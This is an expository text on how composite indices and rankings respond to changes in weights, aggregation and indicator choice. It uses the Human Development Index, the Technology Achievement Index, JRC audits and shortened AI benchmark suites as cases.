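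The share $\varepsilon$ expresses how much doubt there is about the original weights. If $a$ is the leader's margin under the original weights and $b$ is the largest margin by which any weighting could put the other item ahead, the order is safe as long as $\varepsilon$ is no greater than

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Under the panel's weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, A leads B by 1.5 points. A does worst against B when all the weight is on safety readiness, where B leads by 30 points. The robustness of A's lead over B is therefore 1.5/(1.5 + 30), or 4.8 per cent. A leads C by 10 points and could trail by 60, so the robustness of that lead is 10/(10 + 60), or 14.3 per cent.

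The size of a lead is a poor guide to its robustness. In the 2004 Human Development Index, Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada by the same margin, 0.006. Australia did better than Sweden on health, education and income, so no weights could reverse their order. Canada did better than Ireland on health, and the robustness of Ireland's lead was only 14.3 per cent. Iceland led the United States by 0.012, twice as much, but its lead was far less robust than Australia's, at 27.9 per cent.

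Across all 177 countries, Foster and colleagues found that 69.7 per cent of pairs kept their order under every possible weighting. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of 45 pairs did. The overall figure is high partly because the index has only three components and they correlate strongly. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link the frequency of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau and to the statistical association between components. With two indicators and no ties, a pair is fully robust exactly when both indicators order the two countries the same way, so the share of fully robust pairs is 1 minus the Kendall distance between the two rankings.

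Dominance, where one item in a pair leads on every indicator, quickly becomes rarer as unrelated indicators are added. If the indicators are independent, the chance of dominance in a pair is 1 in 4 with three indicators and 1 in 128 with eight. An index with many weakly related indicators will therefore leave most pairs undecided unless the builder restricts the weights. Adding an indicator can break dominance but can't create it between two items that already conflict, so a builder who wants to leave a comparison open only has to find one more indicator on which the weaker item leads.

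Seth and McGillivray object to testing every possible weighting because some weightings put all the weight on one indicator, which defeats the purpose of combining several. They also think it is hard to decide how much to doubt the original weights. Their method instead assumes that people agree on the minimum and maximum weight for each indicator. That may be easier than agreeing on exact weights, but which comparisons count as robust still depends on those limits.

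In a 2016 version of the paper, Seth and McGillivray applied their limits to changes over time and found that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 were not robust, whereas 69.7 per cent of comparisons between countries were. The two results are compatible because a country usually differs less from its own recent past than from a randomly chosen other country, so a fall in one component can more easily outweigh its gains in the others.

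A builder can gradually widen the limits on the weights and see when the ranking starts to change, instead of choosing one set of limits. Permanyer (2012), in *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, does this with a measure of distance between rankings that he derives from axioms. The idea also works with Kendall distance. In the earlier example, raising the safety weight by about 0.03 was enough to change the panel's ranking, and raising it by about 0.155 reversed the ranking completely. Readers can then see how much disagreement about safety the ranking can tolerate, without having to accept the builder's view of how much is reasonable.

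### Separate indicators

The remaining alternative is to publish no total. Nardo and colleagues quote Andrew Sharpe, who in 2004 divided people in the field into aggregators and non-aggregators. Non-aggregators think the work should stop once there is a good set of indicators, because any weights used to combine them would be arbitrary. Aggregators reply that a single figure can capture something real and attracts attention from the press and policymakers. According to Nardo and colleagues, the economist Amartya Sen at first opposed composite indicators, but the Human Development Index won him over by putting into practice his idea of capabilities, the range of things a person is able to do and be.

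Separate indicators are most useful to people who want to fix something. Nardo and colleagues warn that an index can hide a serious failing in one area and make the remedy harder to find. A developer learns little from a total score of 70, but can see where to start from a score of 30 for safety readiness. A table of separate indicators also serves readers with different purposes, since a company renting computing power and a safety regulator have no reason to weight the indicators the same way.

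Defenders of indices can reply that readers who compare items in a table still weight the indicators, but without stating the weights. If a customer who cares equally about capability and compute chooses A over B and C from their scores, the choice implies a weight of no more than one third on safety readiness. The customer may never have thought about that figure, and nobody else can challenge it as they could a published weight.

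The reply is right about many readers, but it wrongly assumes that everyone chooses by adding up scores. A customer might reject any developer that scores below 50 for safety readiness and choose the most capable of the rest, which is B. The customer then has to decide on a minimum safety score, but not on how much extra capability would make up for less safety.

Size is a bigger problem for tables. The Technology Achievement Index has 184 figures, covering 23 countries and eight indicators, and few people can compare that many without a shortcut, such as counting the columns in which each item leads. Suppose a table has one column each for capability, compute and safety readiness, and developer A leads in the first two and developer C in the third. If the publisher splits safety readiness into three columns and C leads in all of them, C is ahead by three to two, although no developer has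 become safer.

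## How far rankings move when weights change

Wilks's theorem gives reason to expect that a ranking will stay much the same under any reasonable weights, while the Paris panel's answers give reason to expect that it will move. A builder can check by recalculating the index thousands of times with different choices and recording where each item ranks. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) proposed this test for composite indicators in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* and tried it on the Technology Achievement Index.

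### The standard test

The builder first lists every choice that could reasonably have been made differently: how to fill in missing data, which normalisation to use, whether to drop an indicator, how to weight the rest and how to combine them. The builder then gives each choice a set of options, each with a probability. In every run, a computer picks one option per choice at random, calculates the index and ranks the items. After several thousand runs, the builder reports each item's median rank, usually with the interval that contains the middle 90 per cent of its ranks.

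These intervals depend on which options the builder listed and how often the computer picks each one, not on sampling, as the margins of error in an opinion poll do. If the geometric mean is one of three equally likely options, it gets a third of the runs even if nobody favours it, while an option the builder left out has no effect on the interval. FIND's *Sensitivity analysis*, part of the health organisation's guide to its index-building software, adds that the test doesn't cover doubts about the concept behind the index or about missing indicators.

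So far this is uncertainty analysis. Sensitivity analysis then divides the variance of the results among the choices, usually with Sobol indices. If $Y$ is an item's rank, $X_i$ is one choice and $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other choices, the first-order index (left) and the total index (right) are

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad S_{Ti}=\frac{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

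The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the builder settled choice $i$. It is Pearson's correlation ratio, applied to a choice instead of an indicator. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the builder settled everything except choice $i$. The two differ when choice $i$ interacts with other choices, meaning that its effect depends on them.

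Suppose the builder ranking the three invented developers is unsure whether to use the panel's weights or give safety readiness half the weight, and whether to use the arithmetic or the geometric mean.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's weights (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Half the weight on safety (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | C, B, A | B, C, A |

If all four combinations are equally likely, A's ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 3, with a variance of 0.6875. A's average rank is 1.5 under the panel's weights and 3 when safety has half the weight, so the weights have a first-order index of 82 per cent. The same calculation gives 9 per cent for the choice of mean, and the remaining 9 per cent is interaction. The interaction arises because switching to the geometric mean lowers A by one place under the panel's weights but has no effect when safety has half the weight, since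 A is already last. The total indices are 91 per cent for the weights and 18 per cent for the mean, which sum to more than 100 because the interaction counts towards both.

B, by contrast, ranks second with the arithmetic mean and first with the geometric mean, whatever the weights, so the choice of mean explains all of the variance in its rank. How much weights matter can therefore differ between items, even in an index with only three.

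### The Technology Achievement Index

The OECD handbook gives a detailed version of the test on its 23-country data for the Technology Achievement Index, with five uncertain choices:

- normalisation by min-max, by z-scores or not at all
- leaving out one indicator, or none
- combining the indicators by arithmetic mean, geometric mean or a Condorcet-style voting method
- weighting by budget allocation, AHP or benefit of the doubt
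- which of the 20 experts supplies the weights

Some combinations are impossible, since z-scores can't go into a geometric mean.

On average, a country moved almost three places from its original United Nations rank. If the new rankings were unrelated to the original, the average would be 7.7 places. Much of the original order therefore remained, but not enough for a reader to rely on a single rank. The handbook concludes that the index is not a robust measure of technological achievement if experts really disagree this much about how to build it.

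Its researchers then repeated the test with the arithmetic mean fixed, as in the original index. They also extended the test to 72 countries and added the treatment of missing data to the choices it varied. The rankings moved much less this time. The table shows how much of the variance in the average shift came from each choice.

| Choice | Any method of combining: alone | Any method: with interactions | Arithmetic mean only: alone | Arithmetic mean only: with interactions |
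|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of combining | 24.5% | 42.5% | fixed | fixed |
| Leaving out an indicator | 14.8% | 43.5% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Weighting method | 3.8% | 32.7% | 21.2% | 62.3% |
| Expert | 6.8% | 40.2% | 20.2% | 59.2% |
| Normalisation | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Missing data | not varied | not varied | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The first column can understate the effect of weights because it leaves out interactions, which account for half the variance in that version of the test. In that column, the weighting method and the expert explain less than 11 per cent of the variance between them. The method of combining and the omission of an indicator explain 39 per cent on their own, so the weights can be involved in at most 61 per cent. With the arithmetic mean fixed, the total indices of everything except the weighting method and the expert add up to only 24 per cent, so those two choices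 must explain at least 76 per cent of the variance by themselves.

Part of the interaction between weighting method and expert comes from the test's design, because benefit-of-the-doubt weighting doesn't use an individual expert's answers, so changing the expert has no effect in those runs. The distinction between weights and indicator choice is also partly a matter of convention, since omitting an indicator is the same as giving it zero weight.

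The effects of weighting and aggregation on the Netherlands' rank mostly add up, although the OECD handbook presents the country as a clear case of interaction. The Netherlands ranks 6th with the geometric mean and budget allocation, and 16th with the voting method and AHP. But switching from budget allocation to AHP lowers the country's rank by two places under the geometric mean and three under either of the other aggregation methods. Interactions account for 35 per cent of the variance in its rank, the lowest share of any country. The United Kingdom has the highest, at 73 per cent.

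### Top, middle and bottom

The results printed in the handbook are enough to show which parts of the ranking move. The table below gives the average number of places that countries move when one thing changes from a baseline of the arithmetic mean with equal weights. Tied countries share the average of their places.

| Change | Top 5 | Middle 13 | Bottom 5 | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-of-the-doubt weights | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
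| Voting method | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Geometric mean | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The middle moves most in every row. South Korea's fall from 5th to 16th under the geometric mean accounts for 11 of the 13 places that the top five move between them, and the others barely change. Finland, the United States, Sweden and Japan fill the first four places in all four rankings, and the same five countries fill the last five. (AHP weights do break up the leading group, by lifting South Korea to second.)

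Gaps between scores explain much of this. In the benefit-of-the-doubt version, the 12 countries from the Netherlands to Israel score between 0.75 and 0.49, an average of 0.024 apart. Italy, the next country, scores 0.11 below Israel, and no country crosses that gap under any of the four methods. The same drop in score can move a country in the crowded middle down several places but leave the rank of a country near the bottom unchanged.

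Benefit-of-the-doubt weights have the smallest effect on rankings, but they also differ only mildly from equal weights. In this version they all lie between 0.13 and 0.22 before rescaling, and once rescaled to sum to 1 they are not far from the equal weight of 0.125.

### Audits of other indices

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) now runs this kind of test on many published indices. One of the most recent is the *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025). The index groups 78 indicators for 139 economies into seven pillars, five for what goes into innovation and two for what comes out. The overall score is the plain average of an input index and an output index.

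The researchers recalculated the index 5,000 times. They varied the pillar weights, either left gaps in the data or filled them by one of two methods, and replaced the arithmetic mean with means that let high scores offset low ones less, including the geometric mean. For 85 of the 139 economies, the 90 per cent interval was less than 10 places wide. Seven economies had intervals more than 20 places wide, the widest being Brunei's at 33. Those seven ranked between 62nd and 125th, so again the leaders were not among the most uncertain. Ten places in a table of 139 is about the same share as 1.7 places among 23 countries, so this ranking looks considerably firmer than that of the Technology Achievement Index.

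The audit's conclusion gives more favorable figures than its results section. In the conclusion, 90 economies have intervals of 10 places or fewer and only five need caution. Only two of those five are among the original seven. The conclusion's figures may be left over from an earlier edition. The results section is safer to rely on because it gives the width of each interval.

Missing data seem to have mattered a great deal to this index. Until 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals wider than 20 places. Lagüera González and colleagues credit the narrower intervals since then to a rule adopted that year, which excludes any economy with less than 66 per cent of the data for either the input or the output index. They do not report how much of the remaining variation comes from weights, but they found that when the weights stay fixed, changing the treatment of missing data and the aggregation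 method moves only Botswana by more than 20 places.

Other audits have mostly reached reassuring conclusions. JRC researchers found the 2024 European Skills Index robust to changes in pillar weights, aggregation and missing data, with very few exceptions, though they advised care with countries whose scores are close. JRC researchers also found that the scores and risk categories of the INFORM Risk Index, which covers the risk of humanitarian crises, were robust to changes in weights, aggregation formulas and treatments of missing data. SDSN's *Behind the numbers* reports that in the 2019 audit of an index of progress towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, the choices that contributed to the uncertainty were the aggregation method and the set of indicators, and that their contribution was modest.

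These indices are not a random sample, because the JRC audits an index when its developers ask. Developers who ask for an audit probably take more care than most, and the Global Innovation Index's developers also adjusted their index in response to the auditors' suggestions before publishing it. The audit results are therefore good evidence that a composite indicator can have a stable ranking, but weak evidence about unaudited indices.

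Results also depend on whether a test measures scores or ranks. Saisana, Münnich and colleagues (2008), in *Applied Sensitivity Analysis of Composite Indicators with R*, tested a Knowledge Economy Index with 116 indicators. They varied the estimates for missing data, the normalisation, the exclusion of one indicator and the weights (equal or from principal components). Normalisation and missing data caused most of the variance in countries' scores. In the OECD's test, which measured ranks, normalisation had almost no effect.

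Two of the five normalisation methods in the Knowledge Economy test were $x/r$ and $(x-r)/r$, where $r$ is the value for a reference region. The second equals the first minus 1, so switching from the first to the second lowers every country's score by the same amount and can't change any ranks in a weighted average. A large share of the variance in scores can therefore come from a choice that doesn't affect the ranking. Leaving out one indicator had less effect than in the OECD's test, since under equal weights each of the 116 indicators carries less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

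### The width of the range

The builder of any index can make its weights look unimportant by varying them only slightly. In the earlier example of the invented developers, the weight on safety readiness could vary evenly around the panel's 0.30, with capability and compute sharing the rest equally.

| Range tested for the safety weight | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 to 0.33 (±10%) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
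| 0.225 to 0.375 (±25%) | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.45 (±50%) | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| 0 to 1 | 33% | 12% | 55% |

Every row uses the same index and data. A builder who varied the weights by ±10 per cent could truthfully report that the ranking never changed in thousands of runs.

A further drawback of random noise is that the errors on different weights partly cancel out when there are many indicators. FIND's software adds noise to each weight, up to a percentage the user sets with a slider. The table below compares noise of ±25 per cent around equal weights with weights that panels and experts gave. It uses $c$, Rozeboom's measure of how uneven the weights are, and gives the expected Kendall distance from the equal-weight ranking for an index of eight standardised, normally distributed indicators.

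| Weights | $c$ | Kendall distance if indicators are uncorrelated | Kendall distance if every pair correlates at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights with ±25% noise | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Technology panel's average, budget allocation | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Technology panel's average, AHP | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| As uneven as 25 points on each of four indicators out of six | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

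Even if the indicators are unrelated, ±25 per cent noise reverses only about one pair in twenty, so almost any index would pass such a test. Three of the 14 experts in Paris gave weights about five times as uneven as the noise, and the last row matches their answers. The estimates in the last column are realistic. On the actual Technology Achievement Index, replacing equal weights with the budget allocation weights gave a Kendall distance of 0.04.

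The audit of the Global Innovation Index used wider but still limited ranges. Each input pillar could take between 10 and 30 per cent of the input index, around a published weight of 20, and each output pillar between 40 and 60 per cent of the output index. The researchers chose these limits partly to keep inputs and outputs on an equal footing, as the index's developers intend, so the test can't show what would happen if a reader cared mainly about outputs. It also varied only the weights of the pillars, not those of the indicators inside them. FIND's software does the same for any index with more than two levels.

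Lagüera González and colleagues also scored each economy with the weights most favourable to it, and the results had a correlation of 0.995 with the published scores. They acknowledge that the correlation is this high partly because they required each pillar to supply between 5 and 20 per cent of an economy's score.

Some methods of asking experts limit the range of possible weights before any test begins. For an index of landscape fragmentation in Sardinia, De Montis, Serra and colleagues (2021, *To Weight or Not to Weight, That Is the Question*) asked people to rate the importance of three indicators on a five-step scale. They converted each average rating $m$ into a weight proportional to $1.5^{\,m-1}$. If two indicators' average ratings are half a step apart, one weight is only 22 per cent larger than the other, and the largest possible weight is about five times the smallest. With a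 different base, the same ratings would have produced more or less extreme weights.

De Montis and colleagues argue that weighting is worthwhile if it changes the ranking, because the new index is more informative, and that if it doesn't, the effort may still have helped people accept the result. On this reasoning, no result could count against weighting. A large change in the ranking doesn't make it more accurate, so the builder still needs some reason to prefer the new weights.

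### When weights matter most

How far ranks can move also depends on how strongly the indicators correlate. The five input pillars of the Global Innovation Index share one statistical dimension that accounts for 80 per cent of their variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.75. If every pair correlated at that level and the pillars had equal spreads, even the most uneven weights in the audit's range would produce an input index that correlates with the published one at 0.994. Putting all the weight on a single pillar would still give a correlation of 0.89, so Wilks's theorem describes this index well.

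It describes the Technology Achievement Index less well. The index's largest dimension accounts for only 42 per cent of the variance, so the average correlation between indicators can't be much above 0.33. Technology exports and years of schooling load in opposite directions on that dimension, and AHP gave both well above an equal share of the weight.

A single new indicator can bring this kind of conflict into an index whose other indicators mostly agree. In 2025 the Global Innovation Index's developers added a measure of how young a country's population is, on the grounds that young populations have potential for future innovation. The measure has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index. Lagüera González and colleagues warn that such an indicator can make the ranking more sensitive to weights, and suggest keeping it as background information. It has little influence at present because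 it is one of 78 indicators, but giving potential more weight would move many African countries up the ranking. The audit could not have shown this because it did not vary the weights of individual indicators.

Weights tend to be a minor source of uncertainty when the indicators largely agree, or when missing data or an unsettled method of combining the indicators creates more uncertainty. They become the main source when the builder has settled everything else and the experts still disagree. This was true of the index of electronic business from the Paris meeting, which the researchers there tested with each expert's actual answers instead of a chosen range.

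FIND suggests that if a test shows that weights have little effect, further work on them, such as a survey of experts, may have little value. This is sensible advice if the builder already knows how far the experts disagree. But a builder who guessed the percentage on the slider has assumed the amount of disagreement that the survey would have measured.

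## Whether a few indicators can replace many

If a ranking barely changes when the weights change, its indicators probably overlap, and the builder may not need all of them. Stanford University cut its index of national AI strength from 42 indicators to 23, while the AGI Readiness Index used a short list of eight questions from the start.

Each extra indicator takes time and money to collect and needs a weight, so *The Choice of Principal Variables for Computing Human Development Indicators* (Ogwang and Abdou, 2001) recommends the shortest list of indicators that keeps most of the information. It repeats the United Nations Development Programme's point that life expectancy already reflects infant mortality, so an index with both would partly count the same deaths twice. A short list can also cover more countries. The Programme's 1999 Gender Empowerment Measure needed three components and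 ranked 102 countries, but it could have ranked 164 with women's representation in parliament as its only component.

The main argument against dropping correlated indicators is that they still give different results for some items, which may be the ones a reader cares about. Two indicators with a correlation of 0.9 share 81 per cent of their variance. The other 19 per cent may be measurement error, or it may reflect real differences that justify keeping both indicators, and a reader can't tell which from the correlation alone.

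### The dispute over the Human Development Index

Economists have argued about whether composite indices are redundant since at least 1979, when Larson and Wilford compared the Physical Quality of Life Index with income per person in 150 countries. They found a rank correlation of 0.766 and called the index redundant. In a 1991 article, Mark McGillivray asked whether the new Human Development Index (HDI) was "yet another redundant composite development indicator". Its rank correlation with income per person was 0.889 across 119 countries, and he concluded that for many groups of countries it added little information beyond income.

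McGillivray and Noorbakhsh (2004), in *Composite Indices of Human Well-being*, review the replies. One is that nobody had said how high a correlation makes an index redundant. McGillivray's later work with White tested whether the correlation was significantly below cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.70. The HDIs of 1990 and 1991 counted as redundant under both, and Cahill reached the same conclusion about the 2001 index. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh acknowledge that the cut-offs are arbitrary. The test is also more likely to find an index redundant when there are few countries. A correlation with income of 0.80 is significantly below 0.90 in a sample of 119 countries, but not in a sample of 20.

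Income is also one of the HDI's three components, which accounts for part of the correlation. In the 2002 index, income has a correlation of 0.92 with the HDI and about 0.83 with the average of the other two components, the latter calculated from the correlations that McGillivray and Noorbakhsh print. The three components overlap a lot, but a linear formula using any two of them leaves between 31 and 35 per cent of the variance in the third unexplained.

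Noorbakhsh pointed out that the overlap shrinks when similar countries are compared with one another:

| Countries in the 2002 index | Life expectancy and education | Life expectancy and income | Education and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| High human development | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Medium human development | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Low human development | 0.06 | 0.39 | −0.04 |

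McGillivray and White (1993), in *Measuring development?*, likewise concluded that the HDI's contribution differs markedly among groups of countries. Grouping countries with similar HDI scores causes some of the drop in the table, since it produces the kind of trade-off McClelland described among graduate applicants. But a reader comparing countries with similar scores faces the same trade-offs, so the low correlations are the relevant ones for that reader.

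The other reply is that how much redundancy matters depends on the index's purpose. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh accept that it matters if the HDI exists to rank countries, but it matters much less if the aim is to draw governments' attention to health and education. A government that raised incomes at the expense of health would look successful if judged by income alone, even if the two had been closely correlated before.

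Cahill (2005), in *Is the Human Development Index Redundant?*, found that versions of the HDI with only two of its three components correlate very highly with the full index. He noted that this can mean either that the HDI is robust to its weights or that it is largely redundant. *How Robust is the Human Development Index?* describes an alternative index that uses four times as many statistics and shares only life expectancy with the HDI, yet also correlates very closely with it. Citing stable rankings as a merit of the HDI therefore means accepting that a shorter index would have ranked most countries in much the same way.

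### Dropping an indicator changes the weights

The simplest way to shorten a list is a correlation threshold. The builder calculates the correlation between every pair of indicators, picks a cut-off such as 0.9, and drops one indicator from each pair that reaches it. The number of indicators left can depend on which one the builder drops first. If P correlates at 0.9 with both Q and R, the correlation between Q and R can be as low as 0.62, which is below the cut-off. A builder who drops P then keeps both Q and R, while one who drops Q and R keeps only P.

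Checking correlations between pairs of indicators can also miss redundancy. An indicator that is the sum of two uncorrelated indicators with equal spreads has a correlation of only 0.71 with each, although the two together predict it perfectly. The builder can find such cases by regressing each indicator on all the others.

Among the three invented developers, capability and compute have a correlation of 0.96, so a threshold of 0.9 would remove one of these two indicators. Three developers are far too few for a reliable correlation, but enough to illustrate the effect of removing an indicator. The table starts from the panel's weights, and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 in every row except the last.

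| Indicator dropped | Remaining weights | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 70.25 | 68.75 | 60.25 | A, B, C |
| Compute | capability 0.538, safety 0.462 | 62.3 | 65.4 | 68.5 | C, B, A |
| Capability | compute 0.538, safety 0.462 | 59.6 | 68.1 | 65.8 | B, C, A |
| Safety readiness | capability 0.5, compute 0.5 | 87.5 | 72.5 | 47.5 | A, B, C |
| Compute, with its weight going to capability | capability 0.70, safety 0.30 | 72 | 67 | 62 | A, B, C |

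Dropping compute reverses the whole ranking, even though capability provides nearly the same information. The panel had given capability and compute a combined 70 per cent of the weight, and safety readiness 30 per cent. After rescaling, capability has 53.8 per cent and safety readiness has 46.2. The builder meant to remove a duplicate but also moved 16 points of weight to safety readiness. Giving compute's weight to capability instead preserves the original ranking.

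For a longer list, regression can show where the weight should go. Suppose the builder drops indicator $k$ and predicts it from the ones that remain:

$$x_k\approx a+\sum_{i\ne k} b_i x_i \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i+w_k b_i$$

Each remaining indicator receives part of the dropped weight, in proportion to how well it substitutes for the missing indicator. In the earlier example of a larger group of developers, the weights are equal and capability and compute have a correlation of 0.85. If the builder drops compute and gives the other two indicators half the weight each, the short index correlates at 0.93 with the full one. If the builder instead adds 85 per cent of compute's weight to capability's, the correlation is 0.97.

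A leave-one-out test measures how much each indicator affects the ranking. The builder drops each indicator in turn, rescales the weights and records how many places the items move. The indicator whose removal moves them least is the candidate for removal. In the table above, that is safety readiness, because capability and compute already determine the order under the panel's weights. The builder would therefore remove the only indicator that ranks the items differently. The test gives a more sensible result in the larger group of developers, where dropping safety readiness lowers the correlation with the full index to 0.89, lower than dropping either of the others does.

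### Principal variables and subset searches

Ogwang and Abdou used a method by the statistician Ian Jolliffe that selects "principal variables". A principal component needs data on every indicator, so it saves no money. A principal variable is a single indicator that stands in for a component. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the principal components of the indicators and the variance of each one.
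2. Count the components whose variance is more than 0.7 times the average. This is the number of indicators to keep.
3. For the first component, keep the indicator that correlates with it most strongly. For the second, do the same among the indicators that are left, and so on.

In the 1999 HDI, which covered 174 countries, the first component accounted for about 85 per cent of the variance and the second for about 9. The average share across three components is 33 per cent, which puts the cut-off at 23 per cent, so only one indicator, life expectancy, is kept. Ogwang and Abdou applied the same method to the Gender Empowerment Measure and the Gender-related Development Index, which adjusts the HDI for inequality between men and women.

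The table also includes three of the reweighted HDIs that McGillivray and Noorbakhsh tested, each with zero weight on one component. The estimates in the last column assume that scores are roughly normally distributed.

| Index | What remains of the three components | Rank correlation with the full index | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI, 2002 | Life expectancy 0.4, income 0.6 | 0.977 | 7% |
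| HDI, 2002 | Life expectancy 0.6, education 0.4 | 0.970 | 7% |
| HDI, 2002 | Education 0.2, income 0.8 | 0.961 | 9% |
| HDI, 1999 | Life expectancy | 0.944 | 10% |
| Gender-related Development Index, 1999 | Education | 0.907 | 13% |
| Gender Empowerment Measure, 1999 | Seats in parliament | 0.840 | 18% |

Ogwang and Abdou describe the correlations in their three cases as near perfect. But for the HDI, a rank correlation of 0.944 means that about 1,500 of the 15,051 pairs of countries change order. A correlation also doesn't show which countries move, and a government would want to know that before accepting the short version.

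The number of components to keep did stay the same over time. Ogwang's 1994 study, which used an earlier version of the HDI, also kept only one. This agreement is weaker evidence than choosing an indicator using one year's data and testing it on a later year's.

The most direct method is to search for the subset that best reproduces the full index. With eight indicators there are only 255 subsets, so a computer can try them all. With 133 indicators there are about 321 million subsets of five. A greedy search needs only 655 trials to choose a set of five. It finds the best single indicator, then the best one to add, and so on. It can miss two indicators that work well only together, because it never removes an early choice.

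The builder also has to decide what the subset should preserve. *Metritocracy* (2025) treats each indicator as a voter with its own ranking, and counts how many indicators place an item in the top three, the top five and so on. A builder could choose a subset that keeps these proportions. If 30 of 100 indicators place a developer in the top three, about three in a subset of ten should too. This would keep some of the disagreement between indicators, which may be lost if the subset is chosen to best match a single total.

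### Why a close match can mislead

A subset that reproduces an index also reproduces its faults. If the panel gave safety readiness too little weight, choosing the subset that best matches the index won't correct the error. The builder needs some other reason to think the full index measures the right thing, such as agreement with an outcome that isn't part of the index.

Shared trends can make indicators look more redundant than they are. Suppose two indicators each rise by one point a year for ten years and fluctuate independently around that trend, with a standard deviation of one point. Their yearly values have a correlation of about 0.89, even though their fluctuations are uncorrelated. An index builder who relied on the correlation across all ten years would drop one indicator, and the index would no longer show when the two diverged. Correlating the yearly changes, or removing the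 trend first, avoids this mistake.

Indicators can also correlate strongly within a single year if the items range from very weak to very strong. The HDI's components correlate strongly across all countries partly because rich countries do better on all of them. Similarly, newer and larger AI models tend to beat older and smaller ones at nearly everything. Correlations across the whole range are therefore little evidence of whether the indicators would rank two leading models the same way.

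A short list is also easier to game. In an equally weighted index of 40 indicators, a ten-point gain on one of them adds 0.25 points to the total. With five indicators, it adds two. If the Gender Empowerment Measure depended only on seats in parliament, a government could raise its country's rank by reserving more seats for women, without any change in women's pay or their share of managerial jobs. The correlation between the three components, which was the reason for keeping only one, would then no longer hold.

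In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that AI developers eventually find the simplest way to raise their score on a benchmark, and that this has repeatedly turned out not to be improving the ability the benchmark's name suggests. A long list of indicators doesn't protect against this if every indicator is easy to game, though developers have to game more of them for the same gain.

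### Shortened AI benchmark suites

An AI benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks. Testing a model on many benchmarks is expensive. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) cites figures of more than 4,000 hours of processor time, or over $10,000 in fees, to run one model through HELM, a large suite from Stanford. To reduce this, it keeps only 100 examples from each part of a suite. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes this way of reducing testing from another, predicting a model's scores on whole benchmarks it was never tested on.

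Researchers who shorten a benchmark usually put a lot of effort into picking the most informative questions. In tests reported in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), this choice mattered much less than using a regression to predict the full score. The tests covered 19 benchmarks with full results for at least 84 models each, and used three quarters of the models to predict the full scores of the rest from 50 questions. A regression fitted to 50 random questions had an error 37 per cent smaller than the plain average on 50 random questions. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets raised the improvement only to 42 per cent, and the improvement from the most advanced earlier method was 30 per cent.

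*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) agrees about the regression but finds that selection can still help. It combines a more flexible regression with a rule that prefers questions closely related to the full score but not to one another. This combination predicted scores and rankings better than existing methods, except where data were very scarce.

Zhang and colleagues then made the test harder by predicting the strongest models from weaker ones, as someone testing a new release has to do. Most methods no longer did better than the plain average. The exception starts from that average and corrects it:

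$$\hat{s}=\bar{s}_{\text{sample}}+\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\bar{p}_{\text{rest}}-\bar{p}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions asked, out of $N$ in the benchmark, and $\bar p$ is the average score that a regression on older models' answers predicts for the new model. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the regression predicts 55 per cent on those 50 and 52 per cent on the other 950. The sampled questions were probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to 60 − 0.95 × 3, or 57.15 per cent. If the regression underpredicts the new model's score by the same amount on every question, the error cancels. But the gains were modest, and they shrank as the new models outperformed the old ones by more.

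Work from 2026 has further reduced the number of questions needed. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) takes into account which wrong option a model picked, and comes close to the full ranking with about 40 multiple-choice questions, while earlier methods typically needed about 100. For *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions. Their method chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, and after 16 questions it predicts scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 per cent. By comparison, if a model got half of 16 random questions from a single benchmark right, its score on them would typically be about 10 points away from its true score.

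The closest parallel to shortening a composite indicator comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, although only 23 per cent of the possible scores existed. After stretching the percentage scales near 0 and 100, they modelled each score as

$$\hat{x}_{mb}=\mu+a_m+c_b+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how far model $m$ stands above or below it, and $c_b$ does the same for benchmark $b$. The last two terms allow for models that are better at some kinds of task than others. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the typical (median) error of the predictions was 4.6 points. That is respectable for such data, since different testing software can shift the same score by more than five points.

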